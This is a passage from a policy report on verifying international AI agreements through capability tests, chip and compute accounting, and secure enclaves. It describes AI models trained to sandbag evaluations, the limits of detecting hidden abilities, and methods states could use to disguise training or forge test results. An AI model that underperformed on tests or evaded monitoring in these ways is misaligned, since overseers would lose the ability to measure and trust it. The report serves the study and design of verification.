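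The exercise is also a fairly close imitation of what a verifier would face. Taylor and colleagues list as a limitation that the red team deliberately trained its models to sandbag, which resembles a malicious developer more than a model that learns to sandbag by accident. But a verifier who suspects a rival state is concerned with malicious developers. A state would have more people and time than this red team, though, and the inspectors would probably not get the weights, which the blue team had.

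More encouragingly, training on a single correct demonstration of a test question brought out the full ability of every sandbagging model. It also raised the scores of some honest models, so a jump in the score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. But a verifier checking a ceiling claim only needs to know what the model can do, and the score after training is a better guide to that than the score before.

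Training a model on demonstrations to uncover a hidden ability has two weaknesses. The demonstration had to come from the same kind of task, because training on other tasks did not reliably uncover the ability. To test whether a model can help with a biological weapon, the verifier would therefore have to write at least one correct example of such help, and for an ability that no human has, there might be nobody who could write the demonstration. The researchers also note that the red team's models may have been easier to unlock than a model that sandbags in pursuit of its own aim.

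The two states would also have to agree on what the ceiling covers. Even if a test accurately measures a model's present ability, a little more training might raise it, and the owner could do that training the day after the inspectors left. A useful ceiling claim would specify how much further training it allows for.

### What deeper access would add, and why a rival would refuse it

Testers who can only send questions have to use the developer's harness or build their own, and the ARC-AGI-3 results show how much the harness can matter. The next step would be to let testers control the harness and the budget, and to give them a version of the model without its trained refusals, so they could avoid mistaking unwillingness for inability. But the prover would then have to create and guard a more dangerous version of its own model for a rival to question.

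Access to the model's internal activity would let testers look for signs of ability or deception that don't appear in its answers. In the sandbagging experiment, classifiers reading this activity gave better evidence than the transcripts. They correctly flagged one of the sandbaggers on many tasks. But they also raised false alarms over harmless habits such as double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. Li and colleagues note that outsiders can't use these methods on the leading closed models because they don't have access to the models' internal activity.

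Unrestricted access of this kind could also reveal the weights. At each stage, a model multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights. If the list has 10,000 entries, an analyst who records 10,000 sufficiently different input lists and their results can solve for every weight in the table. The model produces one such list per token, so a long magazine article could supply enough. Rounding errors would make the recovered weights less accurate, but a prover would be unwise to rely on that for protection. The prover could give the verifier a single agreed measurement instead of the raw numbers, if both sides trusted the computer that made it.

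Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, gives the best chance of closing the gap, but both sides have reason to fear it. The verifier's demonstrations, like its test questions, could leak weapons knowledge to the prover. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) raises the same risk for cooperation on weapons-related evaluations. The prover would be letting a rival practise changing its best model's behaviour and learn what kinds of training break it.

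Better access might still not be enough. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argued in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that, because evaluation science is immature, many important properties of AI systems might be impossible to verify even if engineers solved the problems of security and of proving which model was under test. The sandbagging experiment a year later supports their caution, since its blue team faced no security barrier and still misjudged most of the models.

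### A capability score beside a seismic reading

Poor elicitation can make a model that can finish a game look like one that can't get past the first level, much as a state can make an explosion of several hundred tonnes look like one of 5 tonnes by muffling it in a cavity, a technique called decoupling. In either case, an observer can't tell from the reading alone how capable the model is or how large the explosion was.

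Physics limits how far a state can muffle an underground nuclear test, because a larger explosion needs a larger cavity, and digging it leaves rubble. Nobody knows of a similar limit on the elicitation gap, the difference between what a model can do and what an evaluation shows. Concealing a more capable model's abilities doesn't require more physical work or leave comparable physical evidence.

A seismologist who suspects a cavity can multiply the apparent yield by 70, the largest reduction in the American tests, and treat the result as a worst case. A verifier of AI claims could try to add a similar margin by lowering the pass mark. In the biological example, allowing for a gap of 12 points would lower the mark from 40% to 28%, and the harmless model, which scored 35%, would then fail. Allowing for the 37-point gap in GPT-6 Astra's results would lower the mark to 3%. Even then, a model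 that scored low because of a faulty harness might go undetected, as the game with six levels shows.

Scores also lack a fixed scale like the one for earthquake magnitude. The 25 points that GPT-5.6 Sol gained on ARC-AGI-3 can't be converted into points on a hacking or biology test. A gap measured on one subject is therefore a poor guide to the gap on another, and governments are least likely to publish results on the subjects that worry them most.

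Calibration could help, as with the charges of known size in the Nevada tunnel. For AI, this means building models with a known hidden ability and seeing whether testers can find it. Taylor and colleagues did this and have published their models so that others can try. To claim a 90% detection rate at the usual 95% confidence, testers would have to find the hidden ability in at least 29 such models without a miss, because a team with only a 90% success rate has about a 5% chance of catching all 29. The 90% figure would apply only to the ways of hiding that the builders had thought of, and a rival state might think of others.

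A ceiling can also go out of date without any change to the weights. People keep finding better ways to use an existing model, whereas the yield of a past explosion is fixed. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the public leaderboard when OpenAI found two settings that tripled its score. A rival that accepted a ceiling claim in June could find it false by August, so an agreement would have to provide for repeat tests, and the prover would have to keep the old weights available for them.

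## Compute accounting

Evaluations can't support a completeness claim, because they cover only the models the prover declares. A finished model is easy to hide, but training one usually takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and inspectors can count the chips. Compute accounting means checking that declared activities explain all large-scale use of AI chips. If they do, the state had few chips to spare for training a secret model.

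A verifier could try to account for inputs other than chips, such as electricity or data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) favors chips because electricity has many other uses, and data and algorithms take up very little space.

### From chips to operations

Developers measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP:

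operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do in a second. Utilisation is the share of that speed a chip achieves in practice, which is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. At 40% utilisation, it does about 4 × 10¹⁴. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore take about 2.9 million chip-days, or 32,000 chips for 90 days. That run would use about one and a half times the estimated training compute of OpenAI's GPT-5, according to figures in Rahman (2026), *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* If a state had a million H100s and hid 1% of them, the 10,000 hidden chips would need about 290 days for the same run.

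The verifier can't be sure of the formula's inputs. An H100 works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a developer who can train with 8-bit numbers needs half as many chips. Utilisation is harder to estimate. Baker and colleagues say it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, hardware and programming.

Suppose a verifier monitors 100,000 chips for 90 days, and the prover declares enough work to fill that time at 40% utilisation. If the prover's engineers secretly reach 50%, they finish in 72 days. In the remaining 18 days, the chips could perform nearly 8 × 10²⁵ more operations, which exceeds GPT-5's estimated total. The verifier could assume 50% from the start, but then an honest prover who managed only 40% could not account for a fifth of its chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier estimate the best utilisation achievable in practice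 and help honest provers reach it.

### The steps of an audit

Accounting starts with each side declaring its AI chips, the sites that hold them and what each cluster (a group of connected chips) has been used for. The locations are sensitive, but less so than the models. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

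The verifier then has to confirm that the list is complete by looking for unlisted data centres and for extra chips at the listed ones.

Next, the verifier classifies each cluster's work as training, inference (the use of a finished model), or something unrelated to AI. Scientists run weather simulations on the same chips, for example, but Baker and colleagues would be suspicious if an AI company claimed to have used $1 billion worth of computing on such simulations.

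Finally, the verifier checks the total against the declared work. It can divide the declared operations by the chips' peak speed and utilisation to get the expected chip-hours, then compare these with the metered chip-hours. It can also estimate operations from the electricity the chips used, or check whether their power use rose and fell as expected for the declared work. These methods all assume that the declared work took place, which the verifier could check by rerunning samples of it.

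A state that wants to cheat will target the step that is easiest to defeat, so the audit is only about as reliable as its weakest step. It could also cheat a little at several steps, for instance by hiding a few chips and overstating how much work other chips did.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six ways to gather the evidence, which they call layers:

1. Security features built into AI chips would record what the chips ran.
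2. Network taps would copy a random sample of the data passing between chips.
3. Analog sensors, such as power meters, would measure the chips from outside, while separate computers that both sides trust reran samples of the declared work.
4. Whistleblower programmes would protect and reward employees who reported violations.
5. Interviews with staff might expose lies or inconsistencies.
6. National intelligence agencies would use their own spies and intercepts.

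They think that any one of these layers, fully developed, could verify compliance alone, and that together they would provide a good deal of redundancy. If each layer had a 20% chance of missing a violation and the chances were independent, all six would miss it about once in 16,000 times. The chances are unlikely to be independent, though, because a state that confined a secret project to a small, loyal team would weaken the whistleblower programme, the interviews and foreign spying at once.

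The layers that depend on people could start soonest. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its Gemini models, so a project of that size has many people who might talk. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how well this would work against a determined state, and that AI may reduce how many staff a project needs. They expect states could get around the three technical layers until engineers make substantial progress on them.

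The report also covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so it leaves out small ones. Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worry more about smaller sites. They assume that the cheater is a well-resourced government, which could combine several clusters of around 5,000 chips into one large training run. They also assume strong political support for an agreement, so where the technology falls short they can rely on inspectors to visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in their Oxford report, are more optimistic about how soon the technology could be ready.

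All three reports favour some form of chip accounting. In practice, governments can either admit a rival's inspectors soon or wait for devices that would make inspections less intrusive. Neither Washington nor Beijing has agreed to admit inspectors, so the MIRI report's political assumption currently looks at least as doubtful as the other two reports' technical assumptions.

### How large a data centre could stay hidden

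Satellites can search for data centres without the host country's consent. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the detection threshold at about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Analysts can identify a data centre by its cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt site fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or chillers, which are unusual on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

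The threshold comes from a single small study of an image classifier, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Deliberate concealment would make detection harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The 32,000 chips in the earlier example fall within that range.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could hide 100,000 H100s on the seabed, out of sight of ordinary satellite cameras. The site would give off up to 200 megawatts of heat. The paper calculates that even a gentle current of 0.17 metres a second would keep surface warming below 0.3°C, which is within natural variation. In a calm lake or cove, the water could warm by 0.7 to 2.4°C, which a thermal satellite might detect.

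Detecting the site by sound would not be much easier. Its transformers would hum at 100 or 120 cycles a second, as transformers on ships and wind farms also do. A floating microphone would need to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres of the site, probably inside the host's territorial waters.

The main obstacle to an underwater site is maintenance. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour, and technicians fix many such faults by unplugging or cleaning a part. Laying the power cable would also require one of the world's perhaps 20 to 30 suitable ships. Teague and colleagues therefore think a state would find it easier to use a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building.

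Sales records can also show how many chips are missing, even if nobody knows where to look. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they use, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have inspectors spot-check sales records from the previous few years, on the grounds that even secret government projects have probably bought chips through channels that leave a trace.

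The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave on the order of a million with no known owner. Most of these probably belong to small companies that aren't hiding anything. But a million H100s working together could complete the 10²⁶ run in about three days, so sales records alone can't rule out a secret project.

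### Splitting a run across many small sites

Chips in a training run normally exchange data so often that developers put them in one building. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a while and only occasionally combine the results with those from other sites, over an ordinary internet connection. *An International Agreement* would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unregistered, and Rahman calculated what a developer could do with sites of that size:

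| Size of the run, in FLOP | Sites | Cost of the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion |

The cost rises steeply because many small sites waste much of their computation. Each can hold only a fairly small model, and the copies diverge between updates. At the largest size, the resulting model would be only as good as one trained in one place with a fifth as many operations. These figures are also extrapolations, since the largest run of this kind that Rahman lists used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a two-hundredth of 10²⁶.

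Electricity records could help find small sites. With cooling, 16 H100s draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American homes. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) looked for ordinary American buildings with similarly steady demand. Among 796 large buildings with measured data, only six had an average demand above 90% of their peak. A national model of 492,000 such buildings contained only about eight. If the measured sample is the better guide, inspectors would have to check about 3,700 ordinary buildings nationwide.

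Utilities already search for hidden loads this way. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing electricity at about 4,000 sites, each using roughly as much power as 16 H100s. The power company compared what it sent down each line with what its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

A cheat could instead put the chips in a factory or office block that already uses a lot of electricity. Parshall counts about 235,000 American sites where 16 chips would raise electricity demand by no more than a fifth, and estimates that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 130 such sites for two years. Inspectors choosing sites at random would need about 2,700 visits a year for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 130. The American workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need only 13 sites, so inspectors would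 need 24,000 visits a year for the same chance.

Rahman estimates 4,706 sites, and Parshall estimates 130. Parshall adapted Rahman's model but assumed a connection ten times as fast and as much memory as the sites need. With the draft treaty's limit on memory, Parshall's figure rises to about 300, still far below Rahman's. Inspectors need fewer random visits if there are more sites to find, and with 4,706 among the 235,000, they would need only about 75 a year.

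A larger problem is that Parshall assumes the meter readings are honest, that every visit to the right site finds the chips, and that the cheat has no private power supply. These assumptions are reasonable for a government policing its own companies. A rival government would have to rely on readings that the host could falsify. It would also need the host to accept thousands of inspections a year, whereas under the test ban a single inspection needs 30 votes.

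Milton Mueller, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require unrealistic control over computers in general. Rahman replies that tracking chips works especially well against scattered training, which is so inefficient that it needs more chips in total. Rahman's largest run would use about 75,000 H100s, and it would be hard to overlook that many disappearing from a register. But Parshall's 130 sites hold only about 2,100, so the strength of Rahman's reply depends on which estimate is more accurate.

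### Monitoring the declared chips

After inspectors find a data centre, they still need to know what its chips are doing. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause together about once a second to exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls regularly. It varies less regularly when the chips are answering users' questions.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that follows this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. In simulations, the detector identified at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. If it made a new decision every five minutes, it would raise about three false alarms a day at a site with no training runs, so a verifier would need to combine readings over longer periods.

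They also tested eight ways of disguising training. The most effective one hid it in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but over a whole day the detector still identified at least 87% of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small experiments, the model also needed roughly two to four times as much computing to learn equally well with the disguise. These results are encouraging for a sensor that clips onto a power cable and doesn't read the prover's data. But no one has tried the detector on a real data centre, and other machinery with a similar rhythm could set it off.

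Sensors built into chips can also help detect AI training. Kimpson and colleagues cite a study in which such sensors identified training with 98.2% accuracy, which fell to between 43% and 87% for the hardest cases when someone disguised the work. A chip could also prove roughly where it is by answering a coded message from a nearby server. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can't be more than 300 kilometres away. The proof depends on a secret key inside the chip, though, and Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. Replacing insecure chips would be expensive. Baker and colleagues put the price of four million new H100s at $120 billion.

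Network taps could reveal more than power meters because they copy the data sent over the network. They are useless if the data is encrypted and the prover withholds the key, and the most thorough versions would require manufacturers to redesign the equipment that connects the chips. Inspectors can count chips in person, but only in places the host lets them enter.

| Method | Needs the host's consent? | What is known about errors |
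|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | No | In one small study, found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below |
| Thermal images of the sea | No | Calculations only; unlikely to work except in calm, shallow water |
| Chip sales records | Yes, for records in the host's hands | Owners known for 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips |
| Electricity grid data | Yes | 0.8% of large buildings in one sample had similarly steady demand |
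| Power meter at the site | Yes | In simulations, 96% detection with 1% false alarms; at least 87% over a day against the best disguise |
| Reports from the chips | Yes | 98.2% accuracy, falling to 43–87% for the hardest disguised cases |
| Network taps | Yes | No measured rate |
| Inspectors | Yes | No measured rate |

Most of the methods that work on small sites or reveal what chips are doing need the host's consent. Sensors for the nuclear test ban can detect an explosion in another country, but a verifier working from abroad could at best find only the largest data centres, and could learn very little about what they were running.

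### Why operations are a poor measure of ability

Even a perfect count of operations would not show what a model can do, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. Rahman uses a 2024 estimate that the computing needed falls by a factor of three each year. Progress may have sped up since then, as the evaluator METR found at Anthropic in 2026. Chips also deliver about 1.37 times as many operations per dollar each year, so on these figures the same money buys about four times as much effective training as it did a year earlier.

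At that rate of improvement in methods, the 10,000 hidden chips that need 290 days today could train an equally good model in about 97 days after one year and 32 days after two. The number of operations needed would fall tenfold in about two years, which in Parshall's calculation raises the number of inspections from 2,700 a year to 24,000. A treaty that sets a fixed limit in FLOP will therefore allow better and better models, while one that keeps lowering the limit will become harder to enforce.

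A developer can also train a model to imitate a stronger model's answers, which takes much less compute than training the stronger model did. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so a model with 30 billion weights that learns from a trillion tokens needs about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a five-hundredth of 10²⁶. A hundred H100s, which would fit in that 12-metre container, could do this in 52 days. The new model would probably be weaker overall than the one it imitates, but it could come close on a narrow subject such as hacking.

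Extra computing at the time of use can also make up for some of the training. A smaller model can get results like those of a larger one if it reasons for longer or makes more attempts. The hacking tests in the previous section allowed up to 50 million tokens for each attempt. For a model with 30 billion weights, that is very roughly 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, or a few hours' work for one chip. An accounting system designed for thousands of chips would not detect so small an amount.

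### Whether compute can still support completeness claims

Supporters can accept all of this and still argue that compute accounting limits what a rival could hide. Better methods help declared projects as well as secret ones, so a secret project with few chips should stay behind. Suppose a state's largest declared run used 10²⁷ FLOP, and the verifier has accounted for all but 10,000 of its chips. In two years, those chips could do about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To match the declared model, the secret project would need methods about four times as efficient, which is 15 months of progress at the current rate. This is possible but difficult, so the verifier would have good reason to doubt that the state is hiding a much stronger model.

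The secret project may not even have two years. A developer who waits can start later with better chips, better methods and more money, and still finish sooner. Rahman uses a formula for the longest run worth starting:

longest useful run = 1 ÷ (growth in chip value + growth in efficiency + growth in spending)

The growth rates are the natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors. With today's factors of 1.37, 3 and 3.5, the limit is about four and a half months, in which 10,000 chips could do less than 5 × 10²⁵ operations. If a treaty reduced the factors to 1.06, 1.5 and 1.03, the limit would rise to about two years. An agreement that slows AI progress therefore gives a secret project more time before its model is out of date.

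Compute accounting gives much weaker support to a claim that no undeclared model has a particular dangerous ability, such as giving serious help with a biological weapon. The computing needed for a given ability keeps falling, and the chips that the verifier can't account for will eventually be enough to supply it. Baker and colleagues accept that no limit based on computing can last indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models, so that governments have time to prepare defences before the same abilities need little computing.

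Accounting also can't reveal a model that already exists. A state could train one before the agreement took effect and then declare all its chips honestly, or it could steal a rival's weights instead of training its own. It could also add a dangerous ability to a declared model with a little further training. *An International Agreement* tries to prevent this by limiting further training to 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of its limit for a new model. A thousand H100s would reach that limit in about three days, and a verifier that accounted for 99.9% of a million chips could still miss that many.

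## Running the test inside a secure enclave

Counting chips can show that a state had little computing capacity to train a secret model, but only a test can measure what a declared model can do. Running the test on the verifier's computers would expose the weights, while running it on the tested state's computers would expose the questions and leave the verifier to trust the score that state reports. A secure enclave, a part of a chip designed to prevent its operator from reading or altering the code and data inside, could solve both problems. The two sides would load the weights and the questions into the enclave, which would release only a signed score.

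### How an enclave proves what it ran

Engineers developed enclaves for cloud customers who don't want to trust the cloud company with their data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how they work. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer certifies the matching public key, much as the test ban's key officers do for a seismic station, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

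When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts the enclave's memory with it. Someone who opened the case and copied the memory should get only scrambled data. As the software loads, each layer takes a fingerprint of the next before handing over control, from the firmware up to the program that runs the test. The chip signs the list of fingerprints to produce the attestation.

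A fingerprint identifies a program but doesn't reveal what the program does. Trask and colleagues therefore want developers to publish the source code of every layer above the manufacturer's own firmware, in a form that anyone can rebuild into exactly the same file. If the enclave is running something else, one honest person can expose it by rebuilding the code and publishing the resulting fingerprint, which will differ from the enclave's.

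### An evaluation step by step

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, set out a protocol for running a test this way. Combined with the procedure that Trask and colleagues used, it would work roughly like this between two states:

1. The prover gives the verifier a hash commitment to the weights, a fingerprint like those of the seismic recordings, perhaps 64 characters long however large the model is. The verifier learns nothing about the weights, but it can recognise the same file if it meets it again.
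2. The verifier commits to its questions in the same way, so it can't swap them after a result it dislikes. The prover learns only that the test is fixed. If the test is short, the verifier adds some random digits before computing the fingerprint, because otherwise the prover could guess the questions and check the guess.
3. Both sides read and approve the program that will run the test. They learn how it will put the questions, how it will mark the answers and what it will release.
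4. One side starts the enclave, which creates a new pair of keys. The chip signs the public key together with the fingerprints of the software. Each side also supplies a random number that has to appear in the signed statement, so nobody can reuse an old one. Both sides learn that a genuine chip is running the program they approved.
5. The prover encrypts the weights with a key that only the enclave can recover, and the verifier does the same with its questions. Whoever runs the computer learns the size of each file, which for the weights can itself be sensitive.
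6. The enclave decrypts both files, checks them against the commitments and runs the test. If it works as intended, neither side learns anything at this stage.
7. The enclave releases the score, with an attestation that ties it to the fingerprints of the weights, the questions and the program. Both sides learn the score and check the signature with the manufacturer's public key. The enclave then shuts down and erases its memory.

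*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes similar checks, in which the enclave signs fingerprints of the weights and of private inputs, and outsiders compare them with commitments the owners have published.

The prover has to run the verifier's secret questions on its model. Baker and colleagues point out that it can protect itself by limiting how much information the test outputs. A result of "pass" or "fail" is a single bit, and a two-terabyte model contains 16 trillion bits, so a verifier could not steal the weights this way. But a verifier who sees only the result may never find out that the model failed because of a missing tool or a badly worded instruction.

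Approving the program can also be difficult. The prover's code for running the model may reveal the model's design, and the verifier's marking code may reveal what the verifier is looking for. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code. Software then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, which includes operations such as multiplying tables of numbers but excludes any that could send data out. This protects the verifier's questions, but it doesn't guarantee a fair test, because hidden code that uses only permitted arithmetic could still make the model perform worse.

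### What the prototypes have achieved

In 2024 the non-profit OpenMined tested an enclave with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. They used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of secret material, according to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues. People spent all but 71 seconds of the 28-minute process preparing and approving the computation.

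Schnabl and colleagues ran a larger test in 2025, with 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. Amazon's enclaves had no AI chips, so the researchers used a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, compressed to fit. It produced fewer than two tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary AI chip, and each token cost about 48 times as much at the paper's prices. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches a run on the same kind of processor without an enclave. The compressed model also scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, against 58.9% for the full version on the AI chip. Most of that gap comes from the compression and a shorter context. Hardware limits therefore made the model look weaker, which is a serious fault in a test of a ceiling claim.

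Nvidia's recent AI chips have built-in enclaves, so running a model inside an enclave no longer slows it down much. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same server with the protection on and off. A well-configured model ran 1 to 3% slower with it on, though standard software could lose 30 to 40% of its speed. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, and they measured only speed, not whether the protection holds.

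The Brussels think tank Pour Demain tested GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, in a secure enclave. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that the enclave added 6.7% to the running time. The enclave added 33.4% when the model ran with software that copied out its internal activity. Most of the increase came from switching off a shortcut that normally lets the processor send the AI chip a whole sequence of instructions at once. Without the shortcut, each instruction crosses an encrypted link separately.

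| Model | Weights | Hardware | Cost of the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, compressed | 8 billion | Ordinary processor | 48 times the price per token of an AI chip |
| GLM-5.1 | About 744 billion | Eight Nvidia H200s | 6.7% more time, or 33.4% when copying internal activity |
| Several models | Up to 397 billion | One to eight Nvidia B200s | 1–3% slower if well configured |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Not published | One Nvidia H100 | Not measured |

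Pour Demain's design lets the auditor's code examine a model's raw internal activity only inside the enclave and restricts what leaves, because that activity could reveal the model's weights. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a similar arrangement.

The table's last row shows the first test in which both sides had real secrets to protect. In the summer of 2026 AVERI, an American institute that audits AI companies, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with questions that no model had seen, on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions. Google could not see the questions or answers, and the testers could not see the weights, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

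This pilot differed from a test between rivals in several ways. It examined whether the model would produce harmful content, not the limits of what it could do. AVERI received the full answers, not just a score, and marked them itself. It then reported to Google in confidence, and nobody published a score, as MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes. Google's engineers found it too much work to rewrite the model's software using only approved functions, so AVERI agreed to run the test with some code that nobody outside Google could check. An intelligence agency would probably not submit its questions to a rival's code that it couldn't check.

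Flash-Lite was the cheapest model in its family and fitted on a single chip. Larger models are harder to test this way. A server with eight B200s has about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory on its AI chips, enough for a trillion weights at one byte each but not at two. Asad and Grunseid did not test models spread over several servers, and Trask and colleagues name this as their next step. Support varies between chip makers. Baker and colleagues list Huawei, Graphcore and Google among the companies that have built or announced enclaves for AI chips, but elsiejang1 reported in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Google's chips still lacked them in October 2025.

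Training a model further before testing it is often the best way to bring out a hidden ability, and enclaves could make this safer. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built a system that attests to both further training and tests, with less than 11% overhead on common operations. The verifier could train a copy of the model on secret demonstrations, test it and let the enclave erase it. The verifier could do this without showing the prover the demonstrations or ever holding the altered model.

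### What a valid signature leaves open

An enclave helps most with floor claims, which state that a model has at least a certain level of capability. If the enclave has no outside connection, a team of human experts can't supply the answers, and the prover can't have prepared for questions it has never seen. A high score would then be strong evidence of what the model can do.

Even inside an enclave, a low score is weak evidence for a ceiling claim. The attestation shows which program gave which questions to which model, but not whether the elicitation was good. An enclave would have signed both GPT-5.6 Sol's misleading first score on the puzzle games and the score it got with better settings. If a developer has trained a model to sandbag, it will also sandbag inside an enclave. Scher and Thiergart say an authentic evaluation needs the right model, a process that is secure for both sides,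 and an effective test. An enclave mainly provides the secure process.

For an identity claim, the commitment gives the verifier a fixed reference for the model it tested. It doesn't show that the prover's army or companies use that model. A different fingerprint also doesn't show how much a model has changed, because rounding the weights to save memory produces a completely new fingerprint, just as adding a dangerous ability does. Schnabl and colleagues deal with harmless rounding by having an enclave do it and sign the fingerprints of both versions.

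An enclave can't verify that a state has submitted its best model. The state could submit its second-best model, follow every step honestly and still receive a valid signature.

### Who holds the keys

All of this depends on the signing key inside the chip and on the manufacturer that certifies it. According to Trask and colleagues, an enclave doesn't remove the need for trust, but it provides strong protection as long as the manufacturer and the company running the computer don't work together against the user. A bank renting computers from a cloud company can reasonably assume they won't, but a rival state often can't.

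Suppose an American laboratory tests its model on American chips in Virginia, using questions supplied by Chinese testers. The US government could order the chip manufacturer to help forge an attestation or to reveal the questions, and the signature would still look valid to the Chinese testers. If the chips came from Huawei instead, the Americans would have to worry that a hidden flaw exposed their weights, although a chip in a locked building would still need some way to send them out.

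The 2026 pilot placed much of the trust in one company. Google owned the model, ran the cloud service, and operated the servers that signed and checked the attestation. Outsiders also couldn't fully rebuild the operating system from its source code, because each build used private signing keys. Trask and colleagues acknowledge both problems and plan to work on them.

The host also possesses the machine, and researchers with physical access to commercial enclaves have broken their protection. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from the threats their system is meant to withstand, while Schnabl and colleagues rely on encrypted memory to stop them. That reliance now looks too optimistic for a contest between states. According to an Intel report cited by Baker and colleagues, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's enclave technologies in 2024 alone. Manufacturers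 can fix some flaws with new firmware, but usually not those in the hardware.

What a host could gain by physically attacking the enclave depends on which side it is. A prover that hosts the test already has the weights, so it would try to extract the test questions, which the verifier can replace, or the signing key, which would let it forge scores. If the verifier hosted, it could steal the weights, and the prover could not undo the theft. The prover will therefore probably insist on hosting, and the enclave will mainly need to be protected against forgery.

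Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on enclaves from several manufacturers to make forgery harder. If the model scored 31% on both an American and a Chinese chip, neither government could have faked the result alone. But each added manufacturer also raises the risk of a leak, because the weights and the questions pass through every chip, and a flaw in any of them could expose both.

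### How physicists proposed to check a warhead

Arms control faced this problem long before AI. Inspectors can confirm that a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead by measuring its radiation, but a detailed measurement also reveals much about the warhead's design. Sometimes a crude measurement is enough. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors used a neutron detector to tell types of missile apart. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites this as an example of a physical check against an objective standard.

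When verification requires a detailed measurement, engineers can put an information barrier around the instrument. A computer inside a sealed box compares the measurement with agreed limits, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and shows only a green or red light. American, Russian and international specialists worked on such systems between 1996 and 2002, but no treaty has yet used one to confirm warheads.

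The barrier has the same weakness as an enclave. The host worries that the box secretly stores the measurement, and the inspectors worry that a hidden switch turns the light green for a dummy. Designers have tried to solve this by keeping the electronics very simple. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser, then both at Princeton, built a prototype around a processor from the 1970s, because its makers are unlikely to have planned to sabotage a warhead inspection decades later. That processor also has few enough transistors for both sides to examine, a few thousand compared with 80 billion in an Nvidia H100.

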